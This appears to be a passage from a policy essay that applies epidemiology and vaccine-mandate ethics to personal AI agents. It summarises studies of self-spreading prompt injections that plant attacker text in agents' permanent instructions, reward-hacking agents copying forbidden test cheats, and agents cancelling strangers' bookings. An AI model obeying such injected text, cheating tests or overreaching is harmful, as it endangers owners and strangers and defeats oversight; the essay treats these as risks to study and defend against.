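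A virus that spreads slowly infects very few machines. In one model, the infected share is roughly 2*e*^(−1/(3*λ*)), where *λ* is the rate at which a virus crosses one link divided by the rate at which owners remove it. Halving *λ* from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the infected share from about 7% to 0.25%. Real networks are also finite, and *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* notes that a finite network has a threshold above zero, below which a virus dies out.

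Among personal agents, the hubs would include busy forums and popular skills. Protecting them requires nothing from ordinary owners, so the existence of hubs supports rules on skill stores more than rules on individuals.

Identical software also changes the threshold. Suppose R is 3 when every agent runs the same program. If agents were evenly divided among four programs and an attack worked on only one, three quarters of them would be immune and R would fall to 0.75. With a single program, an attack that gets past the protection on one agent can get past it on all of them. A precaution that is "80% effective" may then stop four out of five attacks completely and do nothing about the fifth, however many owners adopt it.

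### Do attacks spread from agent to agent?

In laboratory tests since 2024, attacks have spread from one AI agent to another. That year, Morris II showed that a prompt could copy itself between AI email assistants, and Prompt Infection showed that malicious instructions could pass directly between language models. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes both and adds an attack that crossed between different agent programs without any human action.

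In the most relevant test for private owners, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026, *AgentWorm*) ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. Their attack got an agent to save the attacker's text among its permanent instructions and then pass that text on to other agents. The success rate was 63% over 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% with the model Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that each agent meets five others in every round of contact, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per round. But an infected agent keeps spreading the attack until somebody cleans it, so R, the total number of agents it infects, depends heavily on how fast owners act. If owners clean 5% of infected agents each round, R is between 21 and 32, and 95% to 97% of agents would need protection. If they clean half each round, R falls to between 1.6 and 2.4, and protecting 37% to 58%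 would be enough.

The assumption of five contacts is the weakest part of this estimate. A shopping agent may go for days without meeting another agent. Zhang and colleagues also expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where other messages distract agents and people notice odd requests.

One existing setting stopped the attack completely by confining an agent's tools to a temporary workspace, so the attacker's text never reached the permanent instructions. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that the team could read enabled it. Written warnings in the agent's instructions helped much less. The strictest warning reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%.

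*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) got a more reassuring result in a study of messages that persuade an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. It used an automated search to find the most contagious messages. If a message infects a share *p* of the agents that receive it, it keeps spreading when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. Agents that had saved the message in their main instruction file infected 55% of the agents they met, so two contacts each would be enough to keep it spreading.

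Here, a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost totally immune. The warned agent often even got the infected one to delete the message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted even without a warning, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as a much smaller model. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. When the team built a copy of Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, the same search failed to produce a message that spread. They also examined posts on the real Moltbook and found several attempts to spread such messages, but none was very successful.

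These two studies had different results on how well warnings work, probably because the attacks and models were different. Zhang and colleagues' attack could arrive through a skill that the agent had already been told to install, and some of the models they tested were unusually compliant. A warning is easy enough to include anyway, but it would be unwise to rely on one.

OpenAI has also found prompt injections that copy themselves. On 25 September, it disclosed that agents in its simulations had copied such text into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). It saw no effect outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist these attacks. Such training can help considerably. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained against an automated attacker, failed one-sixth as often on its hardest test of direct prompt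 injection. If that improvement carried over to attacks that copy themselves, an R of 3 would fall to 0.5 without any action by owners.

Using a variety of agent programs may protect agents less than the four-program calculation suggests. Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack to Hermes, a separately developed agent program, and it still succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the similar attack on OpenClaw. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a laboratory worm that uses a language model to work out how to enter each new machine, so the machines don't all need to share a flaw. The model is downloaded, so no supplier can switch it off.

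This work shows that an outbreak among people's own agents is possible, though none of it documents one. It also shows that the outcome would depend mostly on how often agents talk to each other, which nobody has measured.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another when no one is attacking them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. An agent could pass that test only by writing code to cheat it, which its instructions forbade.

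In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

That gap may exaggerate the neighbours' effect, since a problem that made one agent more likely to cheat probably did the same to those around it. But experiments that changed only what an agent saw also found large effects. When the record of teammates' work included one cheat marked as accepted, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%.

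The misconduct spread because agents imitated each other, not because anyone hijacked them. An infected agent carries an attacker's instructions with it, but none of these 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, though, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again later in the same conversation.

The remedies also differ. Cleaning an agent's files would achieve nothing, but warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate in the networks to 12% instead of 30%. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

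Most personal agents don't see each other's work, so they have fewer chances to imitate it, but a forum could change that. If Andrew's agent had posted there that the gym's software let it cancel other members' bookings, their agents might have tried the same thing.

### Harms without a threshold

Overreach has no herd-immunity threshold if agents don't learn it from each other. If half of all owners switch to a model that won't cancel strangers' bookings, about half of those cancellations stop, but the rest still do harm. Congestion does get much worse as a site approaches its capacity, but it depends on the total number of requests, so twenty careful owners with a hundred agents each can overload a campsite's booking page.

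This affects who can reasonably ask for an exemption. With an infection that has an R of 3, a third of owners could stay unprotected without endangering the group, but an owner exempted from a rule against overreach has an agent that still puts strangers at risk. Such a rule therefore needs to apply to nearly everyone whose agent can affect other people's property. The harm each agent may do is enough to justify the rule, and herd protection does not strengthen the case.

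### When may the state compel people?

John Stuart Mill's classic answer in *On Liberty* (1859) is that society may force a person to do something only "to prevent harm to others", and that his own good is not a sufficient reason. By this principle, a government may make an owner close his agent's control panel to protect the people he writes to, but not merely to protect his own savings.

Mill did not think every harm to others justified interference. Someone who wins a competitive examination disappoints the losers, but the losers have no right to be spared that disappointment. The same is true when a fan's agent fairly buys the last concert ticket.

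The U.S. Supreme Court considered this question in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak, Cambridge required adults to get vaccinated or pay a $5 fine. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, saying that an earlier vaccination had made him ill. The Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two, but said that such a rule must have a real connection to public health and must not go far beyond what safety requires. It also suggested exempting people whom the vaccine would seriously harm.

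These limits turned out to be weak. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the court relied on *Jacobson*, which had upheld a small fine during an epidemic, to allow the forced sterilisation of a woman whom Virginia considered unfit to have children. Accepting a mild restriction can therefore help justify a far worse one later.

Philosophers have defended compulsory vaccination even while giving liberty great weight. Jessica Flanigan's *A Defense of Compulsory Vaccination* (2014) compares refusing a vaccine to firing a gun into the air in celebration. The bullet will probably hit nobody, but people have no right to impose that risk on bystanders, so the state may forbid it.

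However, one unvaccinated person often makes no measurable difference. Jason Brennan addresses this in *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination* (2018) with what he calls the clean hands principle, which forbids taking part in a group that unjustly harms others or puts them at risk. For example, a member of a firing squad cannot excuse himself by saying that the other bullets would have killed the victim anyway.

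These arguments apply to different agent owners. Flanigan's applies to the football club treasurer, whose open control panel puts forty particular parents at risk. An owner whose agent joins a botnet of millions is more like the member of the firing squad, because the attack would succeed without his agent.

Neither argument explains how to tell which risks are unjust. Driving imposes risks on bystanders, and everyone who loads a busy website adds to its congestion, but few people would forbid either. Flanigan and Brennan therefore need a standard based on how large a risk is and what people gain by taking it.

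Michael Kowalik's *Ethics of vaccine refusal* (2022) argues that compulsory vaccination penalises people for being in their healthy, natural state, and that a person's authority over his own body comes before reducing risks to others. Whatever its merits for vaccines, this objection doesn't apply to agents, because closing a control panel doesn't affect the owner's body, and the owner creates the risk by choosing to run an agent. A government therefore needs less justification for imposing conditions on him than for vaccinating someone who has done nothing.

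Economists Albrecht and Rajagopalan argue in *Inframarginal Externalities* that the economic case for universal COVID-19 vaccine mandates is weaker than the usual theory suggests. An externality is inframarginal if people already do enough for their own reasons that pushing them to do more would help others very little. This could be true of precautions that mainly protect an AI agent's owner, but it is unlikely for those that mainly protect strangers.

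Another argument for acting in advance is that some harm can never be repaired. An essay from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, points out that a drunk driver can't compensate the family of someone he kills, so the law punishes drunk driving even when nobody gets hurt. It applies the same reasoning to vaccination. Few agents will kill anyone, but their victims often can't trace the owner, and many owners couldn't pay if they were found, so a lawsuit is a poor substitute for prevention in those cases too.

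### Why compulsion can be worse than free choice

Even if the state has the right to compel people, doing so can leave them worse off. Brito, Sheshinski and Intriligator (1991), in *Externalities and compulsary vaccinations*, showed that for a broad class of models, letting everyone choose whether to be vaccinated is strictly better than requiring everyone to be.

The reasoning is easiest to follow if the vaccine always works. Suppose a government that has been vaccinating everybody starts letting people choose. Those who find the vaccine especially unpleasant or risky will skip it and be better off by their own judgment. Those who still get vaccinated remain safe, so they lose nothing.

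Free choice isn't ideal either, because people who skip the vaccine can infect each other and don't take this into account. Chen and Toxvaerd (2014) also find in *The Economics of Vaccination* that markets generally produce too little vaccination. Brito and his co-authors show that taxes and subsidies can correct this while still letting people refuse if vaccination is unusually burdensome for them.

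As with security updates, the case against compulsion is much weaker when the victims can't protect themselves, like the parents who paid a thief through the treasurer's agent.

Subsidizing fixes may be most useful against attacks that spread moderately well. *Optimal vaccine subsidies for endemic diseases* finds that the subsidy needed is highest for moderately infectious diseases, because these give people the most reason to rely on others' protection. When a disease is extremely infectious, more people get vaccinated for their own sake. If agent owners behave the same way, a fast and frightening attack would persuade many of them to install a fix, but they might need a discount or a payment to install one against a slower attack.

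### Treating insecure computers as a health risk

In October 2010 Scott Charney, who ran Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing group, proposed applying a public health approach to home computers. He compared an unprotected computer to an unvaccinated person who endangers others. Under his proposal, a device would have its "health" checked before it got full access to the internet. An infected device would have to be cleaned first, according to a passage from his paper in Route Fifty's *Can a public health approach cure the Internet?* (2010). Charney preferred voluntary measures, with governments stepping in if those failed. He wanted the checks to examine a machine's condition without identifying its owner or reading its contents.

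A year later, the law professor Deirdre Mulligan and the computer scientist Fred Schneider argued more broadly in *Doctrine for Cybersecurity* (2011) that security is a public good, like public health, so policy should aim to protect the whole population. They considered patching and isolating machines, as well as making software more varied so that one attack would not work everywhere. They accepted that some insecurity would always remain, and that societies would have to decide politically how to balance individual rights against the common welfare.

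In *The Plan to Quarantine Infected Computers*, Schneier (2010) thought public health was the right way to look at the problem but doubted that quarantine would be easy to extend to the whole internet. In his view, a quarantine works only if infections are easy to recognise, the separation is effective, only a small part of the population has to be isolated, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

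Malware makers ignored the quarantines on university and company networks because there were too few to matter, but they would try to defeat a national one. An EastWest Institute study of Internet health also notes limits to the comparison with human disease, since computers have no natural immune system and human viruses don't attack on purpose.

Schneier's strongest objections were about power. Someone would have to decide which computers to isolate, and people cut off by mistake would need a way to appeal to someone other than a for-profit company. Once the system existed, others would want to use it. Microsoft might cut off computers with unlicensed copies of Windows, film studios might cut off people who share pirated films, and governments might cut off people for what they wrote.

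Charney (2011), in *Advancing the Idea of Collective Action to Improve Internet Security and Privacy*, answered that contracts and laws should limit the checks to device health and forbid any other use of the information. He agreed that cutting someone off could be dangerous if they needed the internet to call an ambulance, and suggested keeping such services available, just as a locked phone still allows emergency calls. On new malware, he replied that doctors treat known diseases even though they can't cure all of them. In his demonstration, which was far milder than a quarantine, a bank warned customers who had opted in that their antivirus software was out of date.

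These answers address the emergency calls better than the misuse of power. A law can forbid other uses of a quarantine system, but a later government can change the law, as the history of *Jacobson* suggests. The safest protection is to give nobody a general power to cut people off, and to limit each restriction to the action that endangers others.

### Four conditions for a restriction

These arguments suggest four conditions for restricting individual use. The restriction should aim to prevent serious harm to other people, which excludes harm to the owner and losses from fair competition. It should reduce that harm in practice. No milder measure should achieve nearly as much. And the burden should be fair, with exemptions for people it would hit unusually hard and a way to correct mistakes.

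"Serious" can refer to a large harm to one person or to small harms to many. If an agent delays 100,000 people by one second each, they lose almost 28 hours in total.

**Warnings** easily meet three of the conditions because they restrict nobody, but they often don't work. Emails to people with infected cameras had no detectable effect. A warning to the agent may work better. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, one paragraph in the agent's instructions stopped nearly all spread, and a developer can add that paragraph for every owner at once.

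Safe defaults meet all four conditions best. Owners who need a different setting can change it, so the default mainly affects people who had no preference. If OpenClaw turned on the isolation that stopped Zhang and colleagues' attack and 80% of owners left it on, an attack with an R of 3 would die out, and the other 20% could keep experimenting without causing a large outbreak. Isolation would prevent agents from rewriting their own instructions, but owners who want that could turn it off.

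Quarantine is easier to justify when someone has already hijacked the agent, because the danger is immediate. Quarantining an agent also meets Schneier's conditions better than quarantining a whole computer in one respect. If the supplier holds back only the agent's messages and payments, the owner can still call an ambulance or work from home. But a hijacked agent is harder to recognise than a hijacked computer, so the supplier should first ask the owner to confirm the action, end the quarantine once the problem is fixed, and allow an appeal to a person outside the company.

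If a flaw affected every copy of Muse, isolating them all would amount to a temporary ban, which would also fail Schneier's condition about size.

Licences for high-risk permissions would apply only to owners whose agents handle other people's money or confidential records. Mill discussed a similar problem with poisons, which have innocent uses but can also kill. He accepted warning labels and a register of buyers but objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because it would make poisons expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get.

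A licence for agents could likewise be little more than a short test and an entry in a register. Suppose it costs an owner $50 a year in fees and time. In the invented example of owners' choices, care prevents $120 of expected harm to strangers, so the licence is worthwhile if at least half of the careless owners who get one become careful as a result. For someone whose agent only compares air fares and does $2 of expected harm a year, the licence would cost 25 times all the harm it could prevent.

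The main weakness of licensing is that it is hard to enforce. A bank can refuse to connect an unlicensed agent through its official service, but it may not notice when an agent signs in with the owner's password. Licences also favour people who have money and are confident dealing with officials. A club could pay for its treasurer's licence, and the test should be free for people who need an agent because of a disability.

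### Would a ban ever be justified?

Banning private agents would prevent all the harm they do if everyone obeyed. In the invented example, such a ban would be better than doing nothing, but it would give up the $19,550 a year gained by requiring care. It therefore fails the condition that no milder measure should do nearly as well.

Poor compliance with a rule requiring care wouldn't justify a ban. The rule still produces a small gain if only a quarter of the group obey it, and people who ignore it would probably ignore a ban too. If the same three quarters kept running careless agents under a ban while the other quarter gave theirs up, the group would lose almost $4,700.

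These figures count only agents' monetary value to their owners, and some of what people would lose is hard to price. With an agent, a person who can't use a keyboard may be able to handle her own affairs for the first time, without asking a relative to read her bank statements. Agents also give ordinary people something like the help the rich get from assistants and lawyers. If companies could use agents and individuals couldn't, a customer disputing a bill in her free evenings would face software that can respond at any hour.

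Privacy is another reason to allow some private use. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home can keep his letters away from every AI company. A government could enforce a ban on home-run agents only by inspecting home computers or monitoring what people do on them, which would harm many people who had never run an agent.

Mill would also have objected to a ban because he valued "experiments in living", which let people learn from others which ways of life are worthwhile. The hobbyists who ran OpenClaw in its first months exposed many of its flaws before companies sold similar agents to millions. But they also put other people at risk, so the freedom to experiment is a better argument for running an agent on an isolated machine with test accounts than for connecting it to a club's mailing list.

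A temporary suspension is easier to defend. Suppose ten million people run the same agent, which is worth $25 a month to each of them, and an attack that nobody yet knows how to stop begins to spread. Suspending every agent would cost the owners about $8 million a day. If the attack would hijack 1% of the agents without a suspension, and each hijacking would cost strangers $1,500, the damage would total $150 million. A suspension that prevented this would be worthwhile for up to 18 days.

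Suspending only the messages that agents send to each other would often be much better, because the attack can't spread without them and most owners would hardly miss them. Either measure should expire after a few days unless the company can show an independent reviewer that the attack is still spreading.
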